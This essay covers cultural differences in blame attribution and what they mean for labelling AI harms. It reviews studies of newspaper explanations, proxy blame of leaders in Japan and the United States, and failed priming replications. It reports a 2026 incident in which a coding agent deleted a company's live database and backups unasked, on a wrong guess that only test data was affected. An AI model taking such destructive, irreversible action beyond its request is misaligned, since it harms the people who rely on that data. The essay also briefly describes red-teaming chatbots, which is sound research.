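# Cultural variation in blame attribution and the annotation of AI harms

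## What blame is, and how AI harms are labelled

Blame attribution is how people decide who, if anyone, deserves criticism for a harm. Psychologists have found that this varies between societies. For the same misdeed, people in one country may talk about the culprit's character, while people in another talk about the pressures on the culprit or the organisation behind them. AI developers rely on related judgments from people who also come from particular societies. They pay these people, known as annotators or raters, to label a system's output as harmful or safe, and use the labels to train and test the system.

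A failure in April 2026 shows how many culprits a single harm can have. A coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Jacobs describes the causes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The agent tried, unasked, to fix a mismatch in login credentials by deleting a storage volume, guessing that this would affect only the test environment. PocketOS had given the agent access to live systems. Railway, the cloud provider, had promoted coding agents to its customers, and its interface let a single command erase a volume without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the data. According to PC Gamer, the incident ended well, thanks to Railway.

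After an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups, the company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, writing of "systemic failures". The Freedom of the Press Foundation traced the loss partly to the decision to give an agent access that let it delete the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes the loss to the agent's "autonomous decision". Bramwell's *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (2026) reports on a Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear who should answer for the failures of workplace AI.

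Few people would dispute the harm label in this case, which records the judgment that something harmful happened. People could easily disagree about the responsibility label, a record of who caused the harm or should answer for it. Psychologists have mostly studied whether culture changes which explanation people choose, while computer scientists have mostly studied whether the makeup of the rater pool changes what gets labelled harmful, so claims that connect the two questions are usually inferences.

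### Four judgments that studies run together

Causal responsibility is the judgment that someone or something brought an outcome about. Blame is the further judgment that someone deserves moral criticism for it. A judgment of wrongness concerns the act, which broke a moral norm, and a judgment of punishment concerns the penalty that should follow. Everyday language blurs these distinctions, especially with the word "responsible". Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, lists four meanings for "responsibility" (causing something, having a duty, being capable of moral decisions, deserving blame). Surveys about AI still use the term, although Malle notes that moral psychologists have almost abandoned it.

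*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) found that outcomes affected judgments of blame more than judgments of wrongness. It was a vignette study, in which participants read short stories and judge the people in them. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Cushman wrote eight versions, varying whether Jenny believed the heat would burn her partner's hand, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. One group of 160 online volunteers answered "How wrong was [agent]'s behavior?" on a seven-point scale. Another 160 answered "How much blame does [agent] deserve?" Across the stories, the characters' beliefs mattered most in both groups, accounting for 62% of the variation in wrongness and 50% in blame. The outcome accounted for only 3% of the variation in wrongness, but 22% in blame.

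Punishment resembles blame in this respect. Cushman gives the example of two drunk drivers in Massachusetts. The one who skids into a tree can expect a $250 fine, while the one who skids into a child faces at least two and a half years in prison.

People can also distinguish cause from blame. Massazza, Joffe and Brewin (2019), in *Earthquakes, attributions, and psychopathology*, asked 127 survivors of the 2016–2017 earthquakes in central Italy to rate ten entities, from 0 to 9, on how far each had caused the damage and how far each was to blame. Nature averaged 7.5 for cause but 5.5 for blame. The Italian state averaged higher for blame (4.9) than for cause (3.8), as did building firms (5.6 and 4.6). Participants had first read a note explaining the difference, so the study provides less evidence about whether people separate the two ideas unprompted. Even after the note, nature was blamed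 almost as much as building firms, perhaps because some survivors still used "to blame" to mean "the cause".

Not every experiment finds clear differences between kinds of moral judgment. Malle cites one in which people gave nearly identical ratings to the same acts whether they were asked about wrongness, blame or what should be forbidden. Few researchers measure several judgments at once, and those who do often average them. This can mislead anyone comparing countries. If one team asks Americans about wrongness and another asks Japanese participants about blame, the Japanese participants may look more concerned with outcomes only because they were asked a different question.

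### The path model of blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes the steps by which an observer comes to blame someone. The observer notices an event that violates a norm, then looks for an agent (a person or group) that caused it. An observer who finds no such agent may feel angry or sad but has no one to blame. Otherwise, the observer judges whether the agent acted intentionally, and the next step depends on that judgment.

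If the act was intentional, the observer considers the agent's reasons. Self-defence or a greater good lowers blame, while a selfish or vengeful goal raises it. If the act was unintentional, the observer instead considers whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so. Capacity covers both foreseeing the event and being physically able to stop it. Observers usually consider obligation first because judging it takes less information. An observer already knows that drivers must avoid pedestrians, but has to find out whether this driver could have braked in time. On this account, people blame an agent for an accident only when they see or assume both obligation and capacity.

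Someone analysing PocketOS would probably follow the model's unintentional branch. Railway arguably had a duty to protect its customers' data and could have required confirmation. PocketOS could have withheld access to live systems. The coding agent is harder to place in the model, since Malle and colleagues reserve blame for agents that can understand norms and adjust their behaviour to them, and people disagree about whether software qualifies.

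Culture could affect any of these steps by changing the norms, how readily people treat a group as an agent, or the duties attached to a role. It could also change how much intention counts. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that the weight of intention varies with collectivism and with relational mobility, roughly how freely people can choose and leave their relationships.

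As evidence for the model, Malle reports that people who have to gather information about a violation usually seek it in the predicted order, and that they revise their blame as soon as the details change. The main rival account comes from the psychologist Mark Alicke, who holds that observers react to a bad outcome or a bad character first and then interpret the causes and motives to fit that reaction. In one of Alicke's experiments, which Kupfer and colleagues describe, people attributed worse states of mind to a speeding driver who was rushing home to hide cocaine than to one rushing to hide an anniversary present, though the accident was the same. Malle considers the support for this view indirect. The dispute affects how to interpret comparisons between countries. If one sample sees more intent in a story and assigns more blame than another, Malle's account implies that the two samples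 infer mental states differently, while Alicke's allows that they may differ only in how strongly they react to harm.

The model has had some success in cases involving machines. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues had 501 people sort mushrooms with the help of an AI app, then imagine that the app's mistake had poisoned a friend. Participants blamed themselves and the AI about equally, the developers less and the friend least. They blamed themselves more if they thought they could have spotted the error, as the capacity step predicts. Those who blamed the AI more did not blame themselves less, so they were not dividing up a fixed amount of blame.

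### Person, situation and group

Much of the cross-cultural research concerns explanation, which comes before blame. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose. A dispositional attribution explains the act by the nurse's character or traits, such as carelessness. A situational attribution explains it by the circumstances, such as a night shift with half the usual staff. A collective attribution explains it by the properties of a group or organisation, or holds the group responsible, as when people say the hospital never took training seriously.

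Researchers measure these explanations in three main ways, and the choice of method affects the results. Rating scales give each explanation its own number, so a participant can agree strongly that the nurse was careless and that the ward was short of staff. A forced choice makes the participant pick one. This reveals a preference, but more situational answers then necessarily mean fewer personal ones, even if participants believe both explanations. Researchers can also code newspaper text by marking each passage that explains the act, sorting the passages by type and counting them. These explanations have the advantage of being unprompted, but they come from reporters and editors rather than the general public.

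### How an annotation project works

An annotation project begins with a choice of items, which limits the harms that raters can find. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 images, each paired with the prompt that produced it. The prompts came from a collection designed to make image generators produce unsafe pictures. They recruited 637 raters through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, and gave them written guidelines on what to look for. Each rater scored the harmfulness of about 50 images on a five-point scale and chose reasons such as "violent" or "sexual". Each image received roughly 32 ratings. Comments were optional, and a third of the raters left none.

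The project then aggregates several raters' labels into one, most often by majority vote or averaging. For a picture of a sleeping man covered in red paint, raters gave "violent" as the reason 28 times and "not harmful" four times. A majority vote would label the image violent and lose the minority view, which one rater explained by noting that the description mentioned paint, not blood. Developers use the final labels to train or test a model or safety filter.

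Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) found in *STAR* that very few reports on safety testing document who the raters are, which makes the typical rater hard to describe. In the older studies they cite, most of the people testing the models were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and men often outnumbered women. Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately recruited a diverse pool of men and women from three generations (Gen X to Gen Z) and five ethnic groups (White, Black, Latinx, South Asian and East Asian), though their quotas excluded anyone older than Gen X. Because this pool was recruited for one research project, it provides little evidence about the commercial workforce.

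Some annotation guidelines ask for the rater's own view, as in Wang and colleagues' question "How harmful do you find this?" Others give a rule and ask whether the item breaks it. When raters give their own views, two who disagree may both be right, and a difference between national groups is a finding. When they apply a rule, disagreement suggests that somebody misread it or that it is vague, and the cultural assumptions of whoever wrote the rule apply to everyone. Small changes of wording also affect ratings, which went up when Wang and colleagues asked how harmful *others* would find the same images.

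The two kinds are hard to separate in practice. Weidinger and colleagues gave their raters a rule from a safety policy and asked them to rate, on a four-point scale, whether a chatbot had broken it. But applying a rule against demeaning stereotypes still requires recognising one, so they assigned those cases to raters from the targeted group. If two raters' scores differed by two or more points, a third rater read their reasoning and gave another rating, and the project kept all three.

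Those conversations came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke an AI system into harmful behaviour, before or after its release, and annotators judge whether they succeeded. Weidinger and colleagues had 225 red-teamers hold 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. Their instructions named the rule they should get the chatbot to break and, in some cases, the ethnic or gender group to target. The failures red-teamers find depend on what they look for. When the team sorted samples of conversations by theme, requests for advice and recommendations made up 954 of the 3,165 that ordinary users had flagged as bad, but only 52 of the 3,976 from the researchers' red-teaming.

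### Reading the comparisons

Many studies report differences between groups as an effect size called Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In an earlier mushroom experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues, people whose app explained its classifications blamed the AI less (3.72 on a seven-point scale) than people whose app gave no explanations (4.15). The standard deviation was about 1.7, so *d* was 0.25. A small *d* from a single study is weak evidence for a theory, and this effect did not reappear in their later experiment with 501 people.

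The term "culture" calls for the most caution. In these studies it usually means the country where participants live or the ethnic group they tick on a form. A rater labelled "South Asian" might have grown up in Pakistan or England. When two countries' averages differ, the cause may be a difference between the samples in age, schooling, language, or experience with the technology. Researchers can better test a cultural explanation by measuring the proposed cause directly. For example, they can ask participants how easily they could leave their friends or employer, then check whether the answers account for the difference between the countries.

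## Explaining murders and trading scandals in American, Chinese and Japanese newspapers

American psychologists long treated dispositional attribution as a human default. Their participants explained other people's behaviour by character even when circumstances offered a good explanation. Lee Ross named this habit the "fundamental attribution error" in 1977. In 1984 Joan Miller reported that the habit is weaker in India. She asked Americans and Indian Hindus to explain other people's behaviour and calculated the share of each group's explanations that referred to personality or attitudes rather than the situation. Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, a textbook summary of her data, shows that this share was larger for Americans and that the gap was wider between adults than between children.

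American and Indian children barely differed at ages eight and eleven, according to *CULTURAL DIFFERENCES*, a psychology blog's account of the study. Older Americans gave more dispositional explanations than younger ones, while older Indians gave more situational ones. This suggests that people learn the difference as they grow up, and it counts against the idea that dispositional attribution simply follows from how human perception works. But Miller compared people of different ages rather than following the same children over time, so her age groups may also have differed in schooling or in when they grew up. Her use of shares has the same drawback as a forced choice.

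### Two shootings in 1991

In 1994 Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng published three studies comparing Chinese and American explanations. They first showed high-school students cartoons of a fish swimming near a group of other fish, and asked how much the fish's movement was its own doing and how much was due to the group. Chinese students gave more weight to the group than American students did. When the cartoons showed a football moving after another object struck it, Chinese and American students gave similar answers. *Culturally Conferred Conceptions of Agency* (Morris, Menon and Ames, 2001) argued from this contrast that the cultural difference concerns social behaviour, not causes in general.

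After their fish study, Morris and Peng examined how newspapers explained two murder cases. On 1 November 1991 (the date given in schoolshooters.info's *Gang Lu*), a Chinese physics graduate opened fire at the University of Iowa. He had lost a prize nomination to another student and appealed without success. He shot his former adviser and several others, then himself. Two weeks later, an American who had lost his job at a Michigan post office shot the supervisor who had dismissed him, other staff and then himself.

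The two researchers collected reports of both crimes from English- and Chinese-language newspapers published in the United States. English-language reporters focused on the killers' traits, such as psychological problems or "a short fuse", while Chinese-language reporters wrote more about circumstances, such as strained relationships or a killer's isolation from his community.

The study included the post office shooting, whose killer was American, to rule out group loyalty as the explanation. People tend to excuse members of their own group, so in the Iowa case Chinese-language reporters might have stressed the killer's circumstances out of sympathy, and English-language reporters might have stressed his character because he was foreign. But Chinese-language reporters also favoured circumstances when explaining the post office shooting, although that killer was an outsider to them.

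*華人沒有基本與終極歸因偏誤嗎？* (連, 朱 and colleagues, 2006), a Taiwanese attempt to reproduce Morris and Peng's third study, describes the original method. Morris and Peng drew nine personal causes and nineteen circumstances from the newspaper reports. They asked physics graduate students in the United States, some American and some from China, Hong Kong or Taiwan, to rate the importance of each. The Americans rated the personal causes higher than the Chinese students did, and the circumstances lower. The Americans also put more weight on character for the Chinese killer than for the American one. Psychologists call this readiness to explain an outsider's bad act by character the "ultimate attribution error". The Chinese students weighted the causes much the same for both killers.

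Morris and Peng also asked whether the murders would have happened under different circumstances. Chinese participants were more likely to think that a change could have prevented them. This is a useful check on the ratings, because anyone who believes the killer's character made murder almost inevitable has to answer that better circumstances would have changed little.

### From the situation to the group

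Suppose a reporter attributes a shooting to how a post office treated its staff. A researcher could code this as a situational attribution, because the post office was part of the killer's surroundings, or as a collective attribution, because a post office is an organisation that people can criticise. A scale that runs from person to situation does not distinguish the two. The same problem arises with PocketOS, where such a scale would count Railway's interface as one of the coding agent's circumstances, even for an observer who held Railway responsible for the loss.

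In 1999, Tanya Menon, Morris, Chi-yue Chiu and Ying-yi Hong began their work on this problem with newspaper articles about "rogue traders", employees who run up large losses through unauthorised deals. American papers mentioned the individual trader more, while Japanese papers referred more to the organisation. Counting mentions is a crude measure of explanation, since a reporter may name a bank only to say where the trader worked.

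Their next study therefore asked people directly. American and Hong Kong students read about a badly adjusted employee who caused problems in a work group. The story could be read as being about a shirker or about a team that had failed to integrate a member. Americans put more weight on the employee's dispositions, and Hong Kong students put more on the group's. Morris and colleagues concede that this result is still ambiguous, because the Hong Kong students may have seen the group as an agent with faults of its own or merely as the background to one person's behaviour.

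To tell these readings apart, Menon's team varied whether the actor was an individual or a group. In one of their stories, some participants read that an agitated bull charged a farmer, knocked him down and escaped. Others read the same story about a herd. Everyone rated the same possible causes, including the animals' aggressiveness and provocation by the farmer. Americans gave more dispositional explanations than Chinese participants for the lone animal, but Chinese participants gave more for the herd. If Chinese participants simply paid more attention to context, they should have favoured provocation in both versions.

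This is the strongest reason to contrast person with group rather than person with situation. Morris and colleagues explain it by "implicit theories of agency", which are assumptions about what kinds of things act intentionally and independently. On their account, an American upbringing makes individuals the most familiar kind of agent, while a Chinese upbringing makes families, groups and organisations the most familiar. They cite a survey in which Singaporean students were less likely than Americans to agree that individuals "possess free will", but more likely to agree with parallel statements about organisations.

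*Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001) offers a theory that extends well beyond blame, to topics such as logic and memory for pictures. It describes Western thought as "analytic", concentrating on an object and its attributes, and East Asian thought as "holistic", concentrating on the whole field around the object. But a general habit of looking at the field does not predict that Chinese participants would blame a herd's character more than Americans do.

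Haste seems to strengthen both tendencies. Morris and colleagues describe an experiment in which people in the United States and Hong Kong read about a medicine mix-up at a pharmacy that made someone ill. Americans with a stronger general desire for quick, definite answers put more weight on the pharmacy worker's dispositions, while Hong Kong participants with a stronger desire for such answers put more weight on the pharmacy's. When the researchers put people under time pressure with the cattle story, Americans put more weight on the bull's dispositions and Chinese participants put more on the herd's. If annotators respond to haste in the same way, their responsibility labels could diverge more when they work at speed than when they take their time. This is only an inference, since the participants weren't judging software.

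These findings concern how people explain events, and a person can trace an accident to an organisation without blaming anyone in it. In *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents*, Zemba, Young and Morris later tested whether such explanations also lead people to blame leaders who played no part in the harm.

### Adding circumstances to character

In a 1999 review of the evidence, Incheol Choi, Richard Nisbett and Ara Norenzayan found that dispositional thinking is widespread across cultures, although East Asians regard dispositions as more changeable. They argued that East Asians also think in terms of character but believe more strongly in the importance of context. *Culture and Causal Cognition*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, likewise describes East Asians as explaining behaviour by the interaction of dispositions and context.

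An experiment that 連 and colleagues describe shows the effect of this added belief. American and Korean participants estimated how many people would lend someone money for a bus fare. Compared with Americans, Koreans expected more people to help when the potential lender had plenty of change and fewer when the lender had only enough for one fare. Their larger adjustments in both directions suggest that they gave the circumstances more weight and had no general preference for excusing people.

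Choi and colleagues add that East Asians avoid overrating character more than Westerners do only when the constraints on the person are easy to see. Studies with essays fit this. When researchers told participants that someone had written an essay on an assigned side of an argument, both Americans and Koreans still tended to assume that the writer believed it. But when participants first felt the constraint by writing an assigned essay themselves, Koreans attributed less of the essay to the writer's real attitude than Americans did. In another study, which did not draw attention to the constraint, students in Taiwan and Hong Kong did not differ significantly from Americans.

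The wording of a story may determine whether a national difference appears. A short vignette that omits details such as a night shift or missing staff gives little relevant information to readers who care about circumstances.

### Attempts to reproduce the difference

連 and colleagues suspected that Morris and Peng's results came less from culture than from their choice of participants and stories. The Chinese participants were students living abroad, and newcomers with little money or local knowledge may notice pressures that settled residents overlook. The two crimes also differed in more than the killer's nationality. The student had lost a prize and ignored a bystander's pleas, and his crime was unusual for a campus. The postal worker had lost his job, his supervisor had mocked him, his colleagues also disliked the management, and postal workers elsewhere had attacked their supervisors.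 Given these details, almost anyone might attribute the student's crime more to his character and the postal worker's more to his circumstances.

The team therefore wrote four versions of the story, so that each crime had a Taiwanese culprit in one version and an American culprit in another. They gave each version to 22 students at National Taiwan University, who rated 28 causes adapted from the original list on a seven-point scale. The average ratings were as follows.

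| Killer in the story | Personal causes | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese student | 4.71 | 4.04 |
| American student | 4.40 | 3.47 |
| Taiwanese postal worker | 3.69 | 3.81 |
| American postal worker | 3.52 | 3.76 |

Overall, these students rated character as more important than circumstances, contrary to what Morris and Peng had found among Chinese students in the United States. The higher rating for character came entirely from the story about the student. For the postal worker, they rated circumstances slightly higher, though the difference could have been due to chance. Changing the killer's nationality did not reliably change the character ratings, but changing the crime moved them by almost a full point. This is good evidence that the two original stories were not equivalent, and that a comparison between a Chinese killer and an American one has to hold the rest of the crime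 constant.

The study is weaker evidence about the gap between countries, because the team surveyed no Americans. Taiwanese students might rate character above circumstances, but less strongly than Americans would. The study does contradict the stronger claim that Chinese people generally do not favour character when they explain such crimes.

連 and colleagues also question the step from noticing circumstances to excusing the culprit. Some circumstances push a person towards an act, as poverty may push someone towards theft, while others hold the person back, as respect for teachers holds a student back from violence. An observer who is alert to the second kind will think that only an unusual person could have ignored strong restraints. Killing a teacher violates a central Confucian duty, so sensitivity to context could make Chinese observers attribute it *more* to the killer's character.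 The ratings fit this idea, since the student scored higher than the postal worker on character without scoring lower on circumstances. But the story about the student also contained more clues to an odd character, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

In a second study, the team tested the claim that Chinese people judge insiders and outsiders alike. A month after Taiwan's 2000 presidential election, 24 supporters and 20 non-supporters of James Soong, one of the defeated candidates, rated possible reasons for his loss from 0 to 100. Non-supporters gave his personal qualities an average of 69 and circumstances 40, while supporters gave them 58 and 50. The two groups' ratings did not differ reliably for Lien Chan, another losing candidate, whom neither group supported, so the non-supporters were not simply harsher judges. An election loss is very different from a murder,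 but the result shows that group loyalty can shape explanations in Taiwan as it does in the United States.

Later newspaper research has also produced less consistent results. Nagaoka (2004), in *News reporting in the West and the East*, compared the *New York Times* with the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a Japanese daily. The American paper offered more dispositional explanations for adult crime, but the two papers did not differ in their coverage of youth crime or media scandals. This pattern could reflect a real but narrow difference, or it could be chance, since comparing several topics gives a researcher several opportunities to find a difference. Either way, results from murder reports may not apply to other kinds of wrongdoing, including failures of AI systems. Newspapers also differ in house style, access to police and what the law lets them print about a suspect, any of which could alter the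 explanations readers see.

Research with children supports the difference more clearly. Carstensen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive diversity in context*, told children aged 3 to 12 about two characters who both jumped into a pool but would not play on a bicycle. Since both avoided the bicycle, the evidence suggested that the reason was the bicycle rather than a character's timidity. The 117 Chinese children in the final sample gave an average of 0.82 situational explanations per trial, against 0.58 for the 108 American children. The researchers preregistered their sample size and analyses, but they had to simplify the statistical model to make it work.

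The gap was widest at ages eight and nine, when American children gave the most personal explanations. Miller had found little difference at about that age, but she compared the United States with India and let people explain behaviour in their own words, while Carstensen's team asked children to choose between the person and the situation. The difference varied with age in both studies but emerged at different ages.

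The results for adults are similarly mixed. Carstensen and colleagues report that an earlier project, *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks*, found robust differences in the predicted direction on only five of its twelve tasks. It did reproduce the finding that Chinese participants give more situational explanations. The attribution difference has therefore held up fairly well compared with much of the research on East Asian and Western thought.

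Even a reliable difference between national averages does little to predict how any one person thinks. Carstensen's team cite a study that gave people ten measures of how independent or interdependent they were and ten of how analytically or holistically they thought. People who scored high on one measure did not consistently score high on the others. A project that hired one Chinese and one American rater could not assume that either would explain a harm the way people in their country do on average.

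### Cultural priming in Hong Kong

Differences between countries may have causes other than culture, so researchers have used cultural priming to try to isolate culture's effect. They randomly assign people who know two cultures well to see symbols of one or the other, then compare the groups' judgments. The participants all live in the same place under the same laws, so any difference between the groups should come from the ideas the symbols bring to mind.

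Hong Kong, a predominantly Chinese city under British rule until 1997, seemed an ideal place to try this. In experiments published that year, Hong, Chiu and Kung showed some students Chinese pictures, such as the Great Wall and a dragon, others American pictures, such as Mickey Mouse and the Statue of Liberty, and others clouds. The students then looked at one fish swimming ahead of a group and rated, on a 12-point scale, whether the others were chasing it (low) or it was leading them (high). Those who had seen American pictures averaged 7.22, and those who had seen Chinese pictures averaged 6.28. When students wrote their own explanations, 84% of those shown American pictures gave an internal one, compared with 52% of those shown Chinese pictures.

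Six later experiments, reported in *Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?* (Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales, 2025), failed to find this effect. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analyses for each experiment and analysed answers from 2,671 people. They first repeated the original procedure with students, then tried newer pictures, adults over 30 who had grown up under British rule, a fish that stood out more clearly from its group, and materials only in English or only in Chinese. In the second experiment, students who saw Chinese pictures became more confident, not less, that the fish was leading.

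The original experiments found differences of 0.38 standard deviations on the scale and 0.72 in the written explanations. Across the six new experiments, the average difference was 0.04 on both measures, in the opposite direction and too small to distinguish from zero. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales think Hong Kong has probably changed. The share of its 18- to 29-year-olds who identified as broadly Chinese fell from 31.6% in 1997 to 8.1% in 2021, and participants in all six new experiments favoured internal explanations more than the original students had. Some pictures, such as Mr Bean's, may also have lost their meaning for young people.

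Other studies reproduced the original finding in the early 2000s, so Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales doubt that it was a false positive. This is not very reassuring, because the successful attribution studies they cite came largely from an overlapping circle of researchers, and the original effects came from small samples, which are more likely to produce inflated results. The two researchers call their own explanation speculative.

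A recent study, *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, did find priming effects among 120 people in Hong Kong and 300 college students on the mainland, but not among 300 older mainland adults. In Hong Kong, people who saw American pictures differed from those who saw Chinese pictures by about 1.2 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. If pictures reliably had that much influence there, the six preregistered experiments would almost certainly have detected it. The new study used a different measure, which combined answers to several questions about the fish. This may have made it more sensitive, but the repeated questions may also have made it easier for participants to guess what the researchers expected. A large joint experiment using both measures could resolve the disagreement.

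Priming experiments don't directly test whether countries differ, because they compare people from the same place who have looked at different pictures. Failure to find a priming effect is compatible with a wide gap between Hong Kong and Chicago, or with no gap. Habits of explanation might also be too stable to change after a few minutes of looking at a dragon or a flag. Evidence for national differences has to come from direct comparisons, such as the one between Chinese and American children.

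The failures do weaken Morris and colleagues' claim, based on priming results, that culture supplies ideas about agency that come to mind at some moments and not at others. Without dependable priming effects, researchers lose one of their few experimental reasons for attributing a national difference to culture rather than to schooling, wealth, law or the particular people who took part.

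## Blaming leaders for accidents they did not cause in Japan and the United States

On 12 August 1985, a Japan Airlines jumbo jet crashed into a mountain, killing 520 of the 524 people on board. The company's president, Yasumoto Takagi, apologised on television, bowed and resigned, then travelled around Japan to apologise to the victims' families in person, according to Columbia Business School's *The Blame Game* (2007). A major newspaper had immediately called his resignation unavoidable, before anyone knew why the plane had crashed. More than two weeks after the accident, Japan's Transport Ministry still could not explain the "abnormal impact" that had set off the mechanical failures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). Investigators eventually traced the crash to a faulty repair by Boeing technicians in 1978. Takagi became president in 1981, three years after the repair,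 according to Aviation Week's *Former Japan Airlines President Yasumoto Takagi*.

His resignation is puzzling if Japanese observers tend to see groups as the cause of events, as the newspaper reports on rogue traders suggested. We might expect people who trace a crash to an airline to put less blame on the individuals in it.

We cannot settle the question from the crash alone, because people had other reasons to want Takagi gone. EBSCO's *Japan Airlines Flight 123 disaster* mentions two other significant incidents at the airline in the previous three years, so critics could have blamed him for a poor safety record. Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone had also ordered a change of management, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JAL Replaces Top Officers in Shake-Up Over Crash*. A scandal at Japan's Health Ministry is a clearer example. In 1996 the public learned that the ministry's negligence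 had let HIV contaminate blood products, causing hundreds of deaths. The minister apologised and took a 20% pay cut, despite having joined the ministry long after the harm.

### From the organisation to its leader

Zemba and colleagues proposed that such leaders attract proxy blame, meaning that people blame them as representatives of an organisation even though they did nothing to cause the harm. On this account, an observer first holds the organisation responsible. Because a company cannot bow, feel ashamed or go to prison, an observer who wants someone to answer for the harm then blames the person who represents the company. That person is its current leader, even if someone else was in charge when the harm occurred.

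Blaming a leader who did not cause an accident differs from blaming a manager who overlooked a pilot's drinking, since that manager contributed to the accident by failing to act. It also fits poorly with Malle's path model, in which people blame someone for an accident only if they think that person could have prevented it. The model could still hold if observers blame the organisation and criticise the leader only as its representative. In the PocketOS case, someone who held Railway responsible and blamed leaders for what their organisations do would also blame Railway's chief executive, even one hired the day after the deletion.

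The researchers tested the idea in three vignette studies. They mainly asked how "responsible" each party was, and they treated responsibility and blame as the same thing. "Responsible" has several meanings, so their extra questions about apologies and pay cuts are important for interpreting the results.

### A speeding driver and a school lunch

In the first study, the team posted questionnaires to 1,000 residents of Kashiwa, a city near Tokyo, and 325 people took part. They read about a shipping company employee who often drove too fast and had hit someone, causing an injury that took a week to heal. The company strictly prohibited speeding. In one version the employee was driving for work. In the other two he was driving his own vehicle on a holiday, to help either a friend or his supervisor move. The supervisor retired just after the accident and a new manager took over.

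Participants rated everyone's responsibility from 1 to 4. The company averaged 3.52 when the driver was at work, 1.78 when he was helping a friend and 1.99 when he was helping his supervisor. The new manager's ratings showed a similar pattern, averaging 2.06 for the work accident and about 1.5 for each of the others. The reason for the drive no longer predicted the new manager's rating after the researchers controlled for the company's rating, as proxy blame predicts. However, each person gave both ratings in the same questionnaire, so the result cannot prove that one judgment led to the other.

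Participants who held the new manager responsible seem to have meant something close to blame, rather than only a duty to prevent further accidents. The team asked whether the new manager should improve driver training and supervision, apologise, or receive a pay cut or fine. People who gave the new manager more responsibility were more likely to favour an apology and a financial penalty (partial correlations of 0.42 and 0.43), but hardly more likely to favour better training and supervision (0.05).

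The first study included no Americans, and its participants may have assumed that the new manager already had some influence at the company. The second study dealt with both problems. Its participants, 56 students at Stanford University and 60 at Gakushuin University in Japan, read that a pupil got food poisoning from a school lunch because the cook had forgotten to refrigerate the eggs. Some read that the school's principal had been in charge for five years, and others that the principal had joined only after the incident.

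Japanese students rated the new principal's responsibility at 2.16 out of 4 on average, while Americans rated it at 1.29, a large gap of about one standard deviation. Japanese students also rated the school as more responsible (3.84 against 2.94) and were less opposed to cutting the new principal's salary (1.84 against 1.03). But 2 meant "not much" on this scale, so the typical Japanese student was unwilling to clear the new principal completely, which is a much weaker judgment than demanding a resignation.

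Both groups rated the cook as the most responsible, at close to 4. Both also held a principal with five years in charge more responsible than a new one, by a similar amount. Japanese students therefore cared about who had caused the harm, as Americans did, but they also assigned the leader some blame because of their position.

### Did participants think the leader was at fault?

Every Japanese student who read about the new principal understood that the principal could not have prevented the poisoning. The researchers asked about this directly and excluded the two American students who thought the principal could have. The Japanese students' blame therefore did not depend on imagining that the new principal had some control over the kitchen, which is the main rival explanation.

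The team also found that students who held the school more responsible held the new principal more responsible, especially if they thought the principal was in a position to represent the school. Their ratings did not reliably depend on how much control they thought the principal had. This second result is weaker evidence for proxy blame than the link with representing the school, because the researchers had already removed everyone who thought the principal could have prevented the poisoning, which left little variation in perceived control to analyse.

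When the researchers considered both ratings together, ratings of the school's responsibility predicted ratings of the new principal's responsibility, but ratings of the former principal's did not. This suggests that the new principal inherited blame from the school rather than from the former principal.

Most leaders are not newcomers, so the third study used executives who had been in their jobs throughout. In it, 81 American and 81 Japanese students read about two lakeside factories that had each released harmless waste four years earlier. The wastes mixed and formed a poison that nobody could have predicted, and residents later fell ill. Depending on the version, the factories belonged to two separate companies, to one company, or to two companies that had merged after releasing the waste but before anyone discovered the harm.

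After the merger, the executives led and represented a company that included both factories, but the merger could not have changed what they did or knew when the factories released the waste. Participants rated the executives' responsibility from 0 to 10. The table also shows separate results for the two largest ethnic groups in the American sample.

| Participants | Two companies | Merged later | One company |
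|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 6.93 | 8.41 | 8.22 |
| American | 5.93 | 4.96 | 7.22 |
| Asian American | 5.13 | 6.14 | 8.00 |
| European American | 5.56 | 3.91 | 6.25 |

Japanese students judged the merged company's executives much like those who had always run a single company, while Americans judged them more like the heads of two separate companies. This is the paper's best evidence for proxy blame. A general Japanese tendency to be harsher on executives would have raised all three ratings, so it could not explain why the merger had opposite effects in the two countries.

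Across the three versions, Japanese students rated the executives' responsibility 1.81 points higher than Americans did, but rated the companies' responsibility only 0.70 points higher. Accounting for the companies' responsibility barely reduced the gap for executives, so proxy blame does not explain most of that gap. Zemba and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have had different national laws on industrial pollution in mind.

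The study compared Asian and European Americans because both groups live under the same laws. The Asian Americans' ratings look more like the Japanese ones, but only about eight Asian Americans read each version of the story. The statistical test also combined the merged company with the single company. Asian Americans gave the single company's executives much higher ratings, which could have produced the result even if the merger had no real effect. The comparison is too weak to rule out law as the cause of the national difference.

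Americans may also assign proxy blame. The researchers note that American baseball teams can fire their managers for poor results that the managers did not cause, perhaps because fans see a team as a single agent. But outside sport, a leader's apology can mean different things in the two countries. Michael Morris, one of the three researchers, told Columbia Business School that an American running a Japanese firm should apologise after an accident even if they were not personally involved. A Japanese manager who did the same in the United States might appear to be confessing.

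### A grandfather's wrong

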